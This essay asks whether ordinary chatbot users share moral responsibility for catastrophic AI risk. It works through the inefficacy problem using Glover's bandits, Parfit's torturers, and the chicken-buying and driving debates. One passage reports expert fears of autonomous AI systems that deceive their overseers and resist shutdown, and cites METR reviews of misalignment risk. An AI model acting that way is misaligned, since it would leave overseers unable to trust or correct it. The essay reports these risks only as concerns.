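# Are ordinary users responsible for the risks of AI development?

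## The question, and how users' money and data reach AI developers

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public through chatbots and other assistants. Some of the people who build these models believe that later versions could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. If they are right, the most obvious people to hold responsible are the companies, their staff, their investors and the governments that regulate them. But the companies also depend on their customers, which raises the question of whether ordinary users share the responsibility. An ordinary user here means someone who uses an AI product for everyday purposes and has no job, large investment or office that gives them power over its developer.

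Suppose a schoolteacher pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that she uses to draft worksheets. She is alarmed to read that researchers at the company think its technology might kill everyone, but she does not cancel. She reasons that the company has so many customers that it would train the same models on the same schedule without her, so by cancelling she would lose a useful tool and protect nobody. She may well be right about the facts, but every other subscriber can reason the same way, and together their fees help pay for the models.

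Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, which long predates chatbots. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Julia Nefsky (2023) says that it arises when serious harm could be avoided or reduced if enough people made a certain choice, but no one person's choice on any given occasion seems to make a difference. Her examples include buying a mass-produced T-shirt and driving to work instead of taking the bus. If buying one shirt changes nothing for any worker, it is hard to say what the point of not buying it is.

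### Bandits and torturers

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his story, 100 armed bandits descend on a village where 100 unarmed villagers are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal, which obviously harms that villager. A week later the bandits want to do it again, but now they have scruples. They tie up the villagers and find 100 beans in each bowl. No one would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one from every bowl. Together they eat all 10,000 beans, just as if each had emptied one bowl, but each can say that he did no villager any harm that the villager could detect.

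Glover rejects the view that an effect too small to notice counts as zero. On that view, nobody did harm in the second raid, although the villagers are as hungry as after the first. He proposes a "principle of divisibility" instead. If harm is a matter of degree, and it takes 100 acts like mine to produce a noticeable harm, I have caused one hundredth of that harm. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 bowls has therefore caused 100 hundredths of a lost lunch, or one whole lunch.

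Glover meant the principle to apply to harms that build up gradually, not to cases with a sharp cut-off. In an election where one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that leaves the result unchanged has not caused a fraction of a victory. But a heater left on during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, and more heaters lengthen it more. It is unclear which pattern AI development follows, because subscription fees accumulate gradually but a company either builds a new data centre or does not.

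Kai Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, calls Glover's case for the principle rather weak, because Glover only points to the unpalatable results of rejecting it. That criticism seems fair. The bandit example gives us good reason to think that each man's share of the harm is more than zero, but we still need a further argument to show that it is one hundredth per bowl.

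In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) gives a grimmer version of the problem in Glover's essay. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, 1,000 torturers have one victim each. Every torturer turns a switch on his own victim's machine 1,000 times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. Every victim still receives 1,000 turns and suffers as badly as before, yet none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

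Parfit holds that each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. He uses the case to argue against the belief that an act's effects on other people can't make it wrong if none of them could notice those effects. He considers two possible explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. The first is that each torturer slightly increases the suffering of 1,000 victims, and the total equals what he used to inflict on one. This assumes that unnoticeable differences in pain are real and can be summed, which philosophers dispute. The second is that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group whose members together inflict great suffering, whatever the effect of his own button press.

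Parfit believes in unnoticeable pains, but he recommends the explanation that appeals to the group because of a further case. One morning a single torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as 500 turns of the switch would produce. He presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree. If they are right, the effect of one press cannot be what makes the Harmless Torturers' conduct wrong, because the Single Torturer's press has the same effect. Most of the later argument about consumers depends on whether an act matters because of its own effect or because it is part of what a group does. For example, the teacher's fee might matter because of what it adds or because of the group she joins by paying it.

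Neither story is very close to a chatbot subscription. The bandits and torturers know what harm their acts add up to, and they cause it without anyone else having to make a decision. The teacher's money goes to a company whose managers and engineers decide what to do with it. The harm may never happen, and the product does some good. So the stories show that "nobody would notice my part" is not a good excuse in general, but they don't show that the teacher acts wrongly.

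They also don't address a different excuse. Glover opens his essay with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because otherwise someone else will. In the second raid, no other bandit would have taken a bean that one man left. A subscriber may well be in the scientist's position: if she cancels, someone else may use the capacity she frees, or she may spend the same money at a rival developer. This excuse, called substitution, depends on what other people would do, whatever the size of the contribution.

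### What "responsible" can mean

It would be easy to argue at cross purposes here, because "responsible" stands for several relations that can come apart.

A person contributes causally to an outcome when their act helps to bring it about. This alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Blame depends on what they knew or should have known, and on what they could have done instead. Someone who subscribed to a chatbot in 2023, never having heard that it might be dangerous, helped to fund its developer, but it would be unreasonable to blame them for that. A person can also be blameworthy without contributing. Someone who subscribes in the hope of hastening a disaster deserves blame for trying, even if the payment fails.

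Liability to repair is the duty to apologise, compensate or put things right. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky retells an example of it from Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who writes on complicity. Two friends go on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks this friend also owes the gardener some response, because the two were having the picnic together. Nefsky points out that Kutz can hold this friend accountable without claiming that they should have acted differently.

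All of these concern something already done. A forward-looking duty is a duty to help prevent or correct something, and a person can have one without having helped cause it. A legislator who has never used a chatbot may have a stronger duty than any subscriber to reduce the risks of AI, simply because a legislator can do more about them.

For AI, the forward-looking question matters most. The catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can yet be to blame for it or owe compensation for it. If it were human extinction, nobody would be left to assign blame or receive compensation. Backward-looking responsibility still applies in some ways. We blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, because he exposed others to a risk, and a user might be open to a much milder version of that complaint. But the teacher mainly needs to know what she has reason to do next month.

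### Expected value, and three accounts of the individual's part

Philosophers and economists use expected value to compare uncertain outcomes. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and add up the results. In symbols, the expected value is *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … , where each *p* is a probability and each *v* is the value of the outcome, negative if the outcome is bad. If, for illustration, a purchase had one chance in ten million of causing a decision that would kill a thousand people, its expected harm would be 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or one ten-thousandth of a life. The purchase would still almost certainly harm nobody. Its expected value could be positive, because the sum also includes its benefits.

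Parfit illustrates why such chances should be counted with the example of nuclear engineers who ignore every risk at or below one in a million. If each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, then many reactors together will soon have run that risk a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe will be about 63%. Parfit concludes that we may usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times. A chatbot subscription might meet both conditions, if it carries any chance of harm at all.

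Philosophers have given three main accounts of how an individual's act can matter in cases like these.

On the threshold account, harm happens when the total of everyone's contributions reaches certain points, where one more contribution causes a large change. Most contributions therefore have no effect, and nobody can tell in advance which few will have a large one.

On the expected-value account, someone who cannot tell whether her contribution will cross a threshold should multiply the harm that crossing it would cause by her chance of crossing it. A small chance of causing great harm can then count as heavily against an act as the certainty of causing a small harm.

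On the complicity account, a person can share responsibility for a wrong because she takes part in it or contributes to it, even if it would have happened without her. Its defenders disagree about what taking part requires. Kutz says she must intend to do her part in something a group does together, which he calls a participatory intention, while others say she need only add to whatever quantity causes the harm.

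The threshold and expected-value accounts work together, and both give the teacher reason to reject her claim that her fee makes no difference, or at least to be less confident in it. On the complicity account, she can be responsible even if the claim is true. Nefsky doubts that this account is enough on its own, because someone who is told to do her part can reply that she doesn't see how a useless act is a part of anything. Nefsky concludes that we first have to show how an individual act could help or harm, and can then add considerations such as complicity and fairness.

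### From the user to the developer

If what the teacher does has any bearing on AI risk, it must reach the developer somehow. There are four main channels.

The most obvious way users' money reaches AI developers is through subscriptions. Part of the fee covers the cost of answering the subscriber's questions, and the rest can go towards salaries, computer chips and training the next model. A heavy user may leave little over, or may cost the company more than she pays.

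Users who pay nothing can still bring in money if a chatbot carries advertisements, because advertisers pay the developer for users' attention. How much a free user brings in depends on how many advertisements she sees and what advertisers will pay to reach someone like her.

Users also contribute data through their conversations. A developer may select some of its users' chats, filter them, and train later models on what remains. It may also learn from users' feedback, such as when they rate an answer or ask for a better one. This data can improve the product without adding to revenue. Whether a conversation is used for training depends on the company's terms, the type of account and often a setting that the user can change.

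The last channel is investment. A developer that spends heavily on new models needs outside capital, and a large, growing user base is evidence that the spending will pay off. Even a free user who sees no advertisements and has opted out of having her data used for training adds to the count. Glover described a mechanism that may apply here, which he called a spiral. When people flee a currency, each drop in the number of buyers lowers confidence, which drives away more buyers. Small political parties hope for the reverse, that votes will attract more votes. If user numbers influence both investors and new customers, one user could contribute slightly more than her fee. Her effect would still be minute, and investors also consider many other things.

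An ordinary user makes a fully deliberate choice only when she subscribes, since she has to enter her card details and can see the charge each month. She knows that she is shown advertisements, but she may never think of herself as a source of income. Some people read the setting that controls training on their conversations and decide, while many others accept the default. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot in order to raise its user numbers and so attract investors. These differences matter for blame, which depends on what a person knew, and for Kutz's version of complicity, which depends on what she intended. They matter much less for causal contribution, since a developer can train on a conversation whether or not the user remembers agreeing to it.

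Users may also know that they are paying without knowing what their payment helps to bring about. Before 2026 many users could have said that they had never heard of the danger, but that has become harder to say. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Not every view means that someone read the post, let alone was persuaded by it, but the warning plainly reached far beyond specialists.

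### Which risk, and how large

Coxon and others have several kinds of danger in mind. Axios sorts the fears into deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons and devastating cyberattacks; autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown; and AI that improves AI faster than people can understand or contain. Some of these could kill everyone, while others would be catastrophes that most people survive.

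Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply to Coxon's post, in which he gave a personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. All these figures are judgements rather than measurements, because there is no record of past events on which to base them.

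METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave as their best guess that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early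 warning threshold.

Hubinger and METR do not really contradict each other, because the high number is about future systems and the low one is about present systems. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. Future systems matter more for the teacher, because whatever is left of next month's fee goes towards what the company builds next.

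The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, disagrees with Hubinger more directly. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he does not worry much about extinction, because humans are spread across the planet, genetically diverse and resilient, and would fight back. He does think the risk of catastrophe is real, and mentions AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. On this view, the problem is that current AI is too unreliable for the power people are giving it, rather than too clever. So someone can reject the extinction scenario and still think that users are helping to pay for something dangerous.

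Users' responsibility therefore depends partly on how large the risk is. On the expected-value account, other things equal, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should attribute one hundredth as much expected harm to a user's fee as a person who puts it at 10%. This account also includes only the part of the risk that users can affect. If developers would build equally dangerous systems on investors' money alone, the danger could be very large and the teacher's contribution to it close to nothing. On the complicity account, responsibility does not vary so directly with the size of the risk, since she may share in a wrong that she could not have prevented. But there must still be a wrong for her to share in, and a company that imposed no serious risk on anyone would not, in this respect, be doing one.

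## Buying a chicken: thresholds and expected value

Philosophers worked out the threshold and expected-value accounts largely by arguing about buying chicken. The example assumes that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than a shopper gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. A reader who rejects that assumption can still follow the argument, because the dispute is mostly about whether one person's purchase affects how many chickens farms raise.

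As Shelly Kagan (2011) says in *Do I Make a Difference?*, a butcher keeps no exact running count of his sales, so buying one chicken seems to make no difference to what he orders. But he can't ignore his sales altogether, or he would run out of stock or be left with rotting birds. Suppose that chickens come in crates of 25, and that he orders another crate each time he has sold another 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order, and the farm raises 25 more chickens. A shopper who has no idea how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, and 1/25 × 25 = 1. In expectation, she does as much harm as if the butcher had ordered one chicken specially for her.

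Kagan then corrects a flaw in this story. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken that day, so the butcher orders two crates. If the fiftieth buyer had stayed at home, the next person in the queue would have been the fiftieth, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. So none of the 67 makes a difference. But if exactly 50 people buy, each of them makes a difference, because any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying at home. The shopper therefore makes a difference only if the day's total, including her own purchase, is an exact multiple of 25. If she knows nothing about the total, the chance of that is again 1 in 25.

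Nothing depends on the number 25. If the butcher orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales, the shopper has a 1 in *T* chance of affecting *T* chickens. Real supply chains have thresholds of different sizes at the shop, the wholesaler and the farm, so the general formula adds them up:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

Each *p* is the probability that everyone else's purchases stop exactly one short of a particular threshold, and each *h* is the harm from crossing that threshold.

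Two earlier philosophers had made the same argument. In "Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism" (1980), Peter Singer wrote that a utilitarian should value the certainty of saving ten chickens a year as much as a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000. In "Puppies, Pigs, and People" (2004), Alastair Norcross supposed that the average American chicken eater eats 25 birds a year and that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken. Someone who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds, so the expected number spared is 25, the same number she would have eaten. Both philosophers admitted that their figures were guesses but thought this didn't affect the argument, because a larger threshold makes the chance of crossing it proportionally smaller.

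All three were defending consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. The inefficacy problem is more serious for consequentialism than for most moral views, because consequentialism gives no reason to object to an act that makes no difference.

### When the buyer knows that no threshold is near

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, denies that the chance and the size of the effect always balance. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts at the start of every month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Someone who reasoned as Kagan does about the butcher might multiply the 5,000 extra shirts by a 1/5,000 chance of crossing that threshold, and conclude that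 buying a shirt causes one more to be printed, in expectation. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record can tell that he will almost certainly not sell 18,000.

Budolfson gives no exact figure for the customer's chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose that sales to other people follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average. The probability that other people buy exactly 18,000 shirts, so that this customer's purchase crosses the threshold, is about 1.2 in 100 billion. The expected effect of the purchase is that probability multiplied by 5,000 shirts, or about 0.00000006 of a shirt. About 16 million such purchases would add one shirt in expectation.

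The result depends heavily on what the customer believes about unusual months. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a celebrity wears one of the shirts this month, in which case any sales total from 10,000 to 30,000 is equally likely. Her chance of pushing the total past a threshold rises to about 1 in 2 million, and the expected effect of her purchase to 1/400 of a shirt. That is still far less than one shirt, but it is about 40,000 times the previous figure. So to dismiss her purchase, she needs to know how rare unusual months are as well as what happens in ordinary ones.

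Budolfson thinks shoppers buying meat are in much the same position as Richard's customers. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as pet food or animal feed. This creates a buffer at each stage between the shopper and the farm. He thinks the buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. A shopper who knows about them can be nearly certain that her purchase won't affect the farm, just as a voter who knows that one candidate has a solid lead can be nearly certain that her vote won't decide the election.

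He adds that farmers respond weakly to small changes in price. Ranchers who own their grazing land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and those who lease it from the government tend to raise as many as their permits allow. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, it would hardly affect the size of a herd. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect of one purchase is much closer to zero than to the average effect, which is the total effect of all purchases divided by their number.

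He is right about the logic. Even if some number of purchases would make a difference, and I don't know how many other people will buy, it doesn't follow that my chance of making the difference is one in that number. I may know other things that make the chance much smaller. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), who defend the expected-value argument in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede this. The remaining dispute is whether shoppers have evidence like the sales record that Richard's customers have.

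That evidence has to be strong, as an example from Eliot Michaelson's *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* shows. A butcher buys chickens in batches of 25 and orders a new batch when he has sold 23. The number that other customers buy each day varies like the total of two twelve-sided dice, so high numbers are rare. A shopper's purchase triggers a new order if the others buy exactly 22, and two twelve-sided dice add up to 22 in three of their 144 combinations. The expected effect is 25 × 3/144, or about half a chicken, so knowing that a threshold is unlikely to be close only halves the expected harm. Michaelson, however, uses the example to argue that a purchase is far less bad than killing a chicken.

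### The evidence from poultry farming

Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman (2018), an economist and a philosopher, reply to Budolfson in *Against Inefficacy Objections*. They agree that there are buffers, but deny that knowing this is useful to a shopper. An egg producer might refill a local warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The warehouse is then a very large crate, and Kagan's argument applies to it. Other waste stays the same whatever people buy, because a firm finds it cheaper to throw some chickens away than to keep track of them all. Such waste doesn't absorb changes in demand. Isaacs and his co-authors illustrate this with two grocers. One orders the number of chickens it expects to sell next month, and the other orders that number plus a thousand. The second grocer wastes far more, but a change in sales alters both orders by the same amount.

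Richard's buffer works only because he prints the same number of shirts over a wide range of sales, and because unsold shirts don't carry over to the next month. Budolfson stipulates that they are made of paper so thin that they fall apart before then. A grocer who sells one chicken fewer than usual still has it in stock when the next order is due, and may order less then or the time after. McMullen and Halteman think this makes shopping very different from voting, because spare votes don't carry over to the next election.

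McMullen and Halteman also accept that most farmers carry on when prices fall slightly. But in a competitive industry some producers are always close to giving up, and these producers do respond. A poultry company might delay a delivery of chicks to one of its growers, or not renew the grower's contract. A large grower raises about 329,000 broilers a year. If the smallest change the company can make is to delay a delivery by a day, the threshold is about 900 birds, and McMullen and Halteman put a shopper's chance of crossing it at close to 1 in 900. This assumes that the shopper is as likely to be near a threshold as far from one, which Budolfson disputes. The figure is useful mainly for showing how small the units of adjustment can be, even in an industry that raises billions of birds.

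Economists can measure directly how far production follows demand. Isaacs and colleagues use an estimate for chicken that the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk published in 2011. The estimate is 0.76, meaning that if buyers give up a million pounds of chicken, production ultimately falls by about 760,000 pounds. Production falls by less than the amount given up because lower demand brings down the price, and other people then buy more. McMullen and Halteman expect the long-run figure to be closer to one because, they argue, farmers' costs set the price over long periods. Their argument requires only that the figure is not close to zero.

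This kind of estimate, which economists call an elasticity, describes what happens when many people change their habits. Budolfson could accept it and still say that one shopper has no effect. Isaacs and colleagues offer two arguments for inferring one shopper's effect from the effect of many.

If shoppers across the United States made a million extra purchases in one week, they would buy about half a percent more chickens than normal. If farms raised 760,000 more chickens as a result, the expected effects of the individual purchases would have to add up to 760,000, an average of 0.76 each. One purchase could have almost no expected effect only if some of the others had more than 0.76. But it's hard to see why one purchase should differ much from the rest. A million purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, and each supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week.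 A purchase in one town would hardly have a much larger expected effect because shoppers in distant towns had bought a few more chickens.

The other argument relies on the shopper's ignorance of total demand. Write *F*(*n*) for the number of chickens that farms raise if people buy *n* in a year. The shopper's purchase changes production by *F*(*n* + 1) − *F*(*n*), but she doesn't know *n*. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that she thinks every number from 9 billion to 10 billion is equally likely. Her expected effect is then the average of a billion such differences. When she adds them up, nearly everything cancels, and she is left with

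[*F*(10 billion) − *F*(9 billion)] ÷ 1 billion,

which is the average effect of a billion purchases. This is true even if *F* stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, as it does for Richard's shirts. The buffers may be as large as Budolfson likes, provided that she doesn't know where in them she is.

Isaacs and colleagues also try a more realistic assumption, in which the shopper is 95% confident that annual demand lies between 9.58 and 9.62 billion. They then calculate that her purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken in expectation. They claim that the expected effect can't be thousands of times smaller than 0.76, but they don't mean their exact figure literally.

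Budolfson also suggests that a signal from one shopper gets lost on its way through the supply chain. Isaacs and colleagues answer with a comic example in which retailers send their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers send theirs by skywriting. Each message has a 10% chance of arriving, so only 1% of the information gets through. But such losses would reduce the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion as the effect of one, and production would not follow demand as closely as it does. This is a good answer to the worry about random losses, but we still need one of the previous two arguments to deal with buffers that stop small changes and let large ones through.

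The philosopher Andrew Chignell has described a chicken business that behaves much more like Richard's. A restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, and its sales have stayed within those limits every month for ten years. If sales fall below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens. Even here, Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, which use up one chicken, increases expected production by more than 0.08 of a chicken. If a chicken's suffering matters more than about 12 times as much as the pleasure of eating the sandwiches, the expected harm outweighs the benefit. They admit that a longer record of steady sales would reduce the expected increase in production.

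The philosopher Richard Chappell, who has long defended the expected-value argument on his blog, doubts that demand is so steady. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he points out that Budolfson's buyer must be able to predict what other people will buy, which is hard when campaigners are urging everyone to eat less meat. Someone considering giving up chicken for moral reasons has some reason to think others may be doing the same, but little idea how many.

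Chappell also gives a more general reply that doesn't depend on how any particular market works. Production falls only if enough people stop buying. If too few people would be willing to stop if morality required it, they can't reduce production even by acting together, so what excuses each of them also excuses the group. If enough people would be willing, they can cross the threshold together, and Chappell thinks that none of them can then be so sure that it is far away. In both cases consequentialism has the same implication for the individual as for the group.

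The second half of this reply seems too quick. Fifty thousand people might be willing to give up chicken if convinced that they should, and any one of them might have excellent evidence that most of the others will never hear the argument. She can then be confident that the threshold is far away, even though *C* is greater than *B*. Chappell could fairly say that the group's failure is due to ignorance, and that he only meant to show that consequentialism does not defeat itself. But a shopper who wants to know what her own purchase does has to consider how other people will actually behave.

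The economic replies are disputed too. Barrett and Raskoff, in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (2023), judge that attempts to prove that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. For chicken, though, the evidence seems to weigh against Budolfson, because production follows demand and an ordinary shopper knows far less about total sales than Richard's customer does. His objection is stronger against anyone who assumes, without checking, that another market works the same way.

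### Harms that nobody notices

So far the argument has needed a threshold somewhere. Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers seems not to have one, because no single press of a button makes a difference that any victim can feel. Kagan admits that such a case would be a serious problem for consequentialism. He finds it hard to believe that pain can increase without the sufferer perceiving it, so he can't say that each torturer does a little unnoticed harm. Instead he argues that the case is impossible.

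His version has one victim and a thousand switches. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If he can't tell any state from the one before it, he must give the same answer after every switch. But with all thousand on, he is in agony and says so, so at least one switch must have changed how he feels. A torturer who doesn't know which one it is has some chance of flipping it, and the expected-value argument applies to him as it does to the shopper.

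Kagan gives the example of a village whose anglers each take one fish too many from a lake, until the fish population can no longer recover. He supposes that some particular fish makes the difference. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can recover and one that can't, just as no particular grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Philosophers call the heap puzzle the sorites paradox. According to *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023), Nefsky thinks everyone has to face this paradox and Kagan can't simply use it as proof that a threshold exists.

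Spiekermann points out that people can fail to see any difference between neighbouring colour patches in a series and still easily see that the first and last differ. If pain works the same way, each state can feel the same as the next even though the first and last feel different, and Kagan's victim need not contradict himself.

In another of Nefsky's examples, someone raises a voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time while a machine displays it in whole kilovolts. When the voltage is close to one kilovolt, the display could change at any moment, and random disturbances in the machine or its surroundings will probably determine when. She concludes that we can't say the display would have stayed at zero without the last tiny increase.

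Chappell discusses both examples in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks "healthy population" is a vague description of something that is not itself vague. Either each fish an angler removes makes recovery slightly harder, or a few removals make it much harder. It is unclear only when to stop calling the population "healthy". In the machine example, if we hold the disturbances at a given moment fixed, there must be a lowest voltage at which the display would have changed. Chappell concludes that some increase, perhaps an earlier one, was responsible for the change. That goes slightly too far, for the reason Kagan gave about the 67 buyers. If the voltage was already above the minimum, no single increase was necessary. But there is still a sharp minimum, which is all the expected-value argument requires.

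Unlike Kagan, Chappell thinks that pain can increase by amounts that the victim can't detect when comparing two states. Someone with a poor memory for sensations might fail to report quite a large increase and still be in more pain. On this view, every torturer may do a little harm, so there is no need to look for a single switch that causes the harm.

A commenter on Chappell's post objected that some morally important things might be vague. If two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, fairness may require only that they get roughly equal amounts, and there is no exact point at which the shares stop being roughly equal. Chappell admitted that this case was more compelling, but thought that each drop away from perfect equality might make the division very slightly less fair. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concluded that Nefsky had found serious gaps in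 Kagan's argument but had not shown that its conclusion was false. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness imply that there is a threshold in every case of collective harm.

This dispute matters less for the AI catastrophe that worries the teacher. In the torturers case, the question is whether a change too small for the victim to feel can be a harm. Human extinction either happens or it doesn't, and it would be just as bad if nobody could detect the part that one subscription played. If her fee raised the probability of extinction even slightly, it would do expected harm, whether or not unnoticeable pains exist. Nefsky's voltage machine is still relevant, since its display also either changes or doesn't, but Chappell's answer is most convincing in this kind of case.

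The argument is also harder to apply to a single event such as extinction. Butchers send out orders every week, and economists can compare sales with production over many years, so a shopper can learn the average effect of a purchase without finding a single threshold. Nobody can observe how often extra revenue leads to extinction. The teacher would have to estimate the probability in some other way, and she couldn't assume that it was one divided by the number of subscribers.

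### What the market has to be like

Refusing to buy a chicken can reduce production only if the producer responds to demand. Michaelson imagines a company called Chicken Demon, whose billionaire owner raises as many chickens as he can because he enjoys torturing them, and sells the carcasses only because people will pay for them. Refusing to buy one wouldn't affect how many he raises. McMullen and Halteman give the real example of governments that propped up farm prices by promising to buy whatever farmers couldn't sell, which let farmers keep producing as demand fell. They say that these policies mostly delayed the response to demand, and that governments have largely abandoned them.

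Budolfson concludes from this that if factory farmers deliberately bred so many surplus animals that no single purchase could affect production, a consequentialist would have less reason to object to buying their meat, even though the farmers would have caused more suffering. Anyone who finds that absurd will want a reason to object that doesn't depend on the purchase's effects, and much of the case for complicity starts there.

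The argument also assumes that the buyer doesn't know where the thresholds are, or at least doesn't know that she is far from one. Kagan accepts that if he knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today and that the butcher orders in multiples of 25, he would have no consequentialist reason to refrain, unless his purchase influenced other people. But if he knew that 24 people had bought a chicken and nobody would come after him, he would know that buying another would condemn 25 birds. The average effect of a purchase is the right guide only for someone who can't find out more, so a shopper who could easily do so can't rely on it indefinitely.

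Finally, other people must not cancel the change. This is the problem of substitution, which Glover's weapons scientist used as his excuse. Venkatesh, who calls it pre-emption and discusses a similar case, points out that expected value doesn't solve it. The scientist would certainly cross a threshold by taking the job, but if someone else is sure to take it when he refuses, the expected difference he makes is zero. Uncertainty about thresholds doesn't change this, because what matters is the chance that nobody else takes his place.

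When one person buys less chicken, the price falls and other people buy more. Norwood and Lusk estimate that these buyers take up only about a quarter of what the person gives up. Michaelson suspects that the share is larger worldwide, because he thinks there is so much unmet demand for meat that the supply of land and water limits production more than the number of willing buyers does. If he is right, a shopper who decides not to buy a chicken may leave more meat for someone else and spare hardly any birds.

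## Driving for pleasure: individual emissions and climate harm

Many philosophers have found it harder to say what is wrong with a pointless drive than with buying a chicken, because one drive adds so little to what the rest of the world emits. This may seem surprising, since driving has the more direct effect. Carbon dioxide from the exhaust goes straight into the atmosphere and traps heat whatever anyone else decides, whereas buying a chicken harms a bird only if a butcher, a wholesaler and a farmer respond to the sale.

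Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the problem its standard example in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He imagines taking an SUV that burns a lot of fuel for a drive on a sunny Sunday afternoon, just for fun. He accepts that climate change is a grave problem and that governments ought to deal with it. But after surveying the moral principles that might forbid the drive, he concludes that no defensible one does.

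### The search for a principle

The obvious candidate is the principle that we shouldn't harm other people. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, but some acts cause harm without being either. Suppose it takes three people to push a car over a cliff with a passenger inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth person who joins them helps to kill the passenger, although the car would have gone over anyway. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks we count the sixth person as a cause because he intends the harm and because what he does is unusual. The Sunday driver does something ordinary and intends only to enjoy himself, so he is more like someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

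This test seems too generous to the driver. If the sixth person joined in only for the exercise, knowing there was a passenger inside, we would still hold him partly responsible for the death. It is also unclear why a harmful act should stop being a cause once enough people do it.

Sinnott-Armstrong also considers a principle against making problems worse, but replies that climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and that his drive won't have that effect. He thinks a principle against joining any group whose acts together do harm would forbid too much. If everyone in an airport talks loudly, the noise may make some passengers miss their flights, but he sees nothing wrong with one more person talking if the others will do so anyway. He also rejects the test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. It would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet a person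 may choose not to have any. Nor does he accept that we must refrain from whatever the law ought to forbid or discourage. Someone who thinks petrol taxes should be higher needn't send the government the difference. And if the drive harms no one, he can't see why enjoying it would be a vice.

Several of these replies assume that the drive makes nobody worse off. If it does make someone worse off, the driver has made the problem worse, and the case for calling the drive a vice is much stronger.

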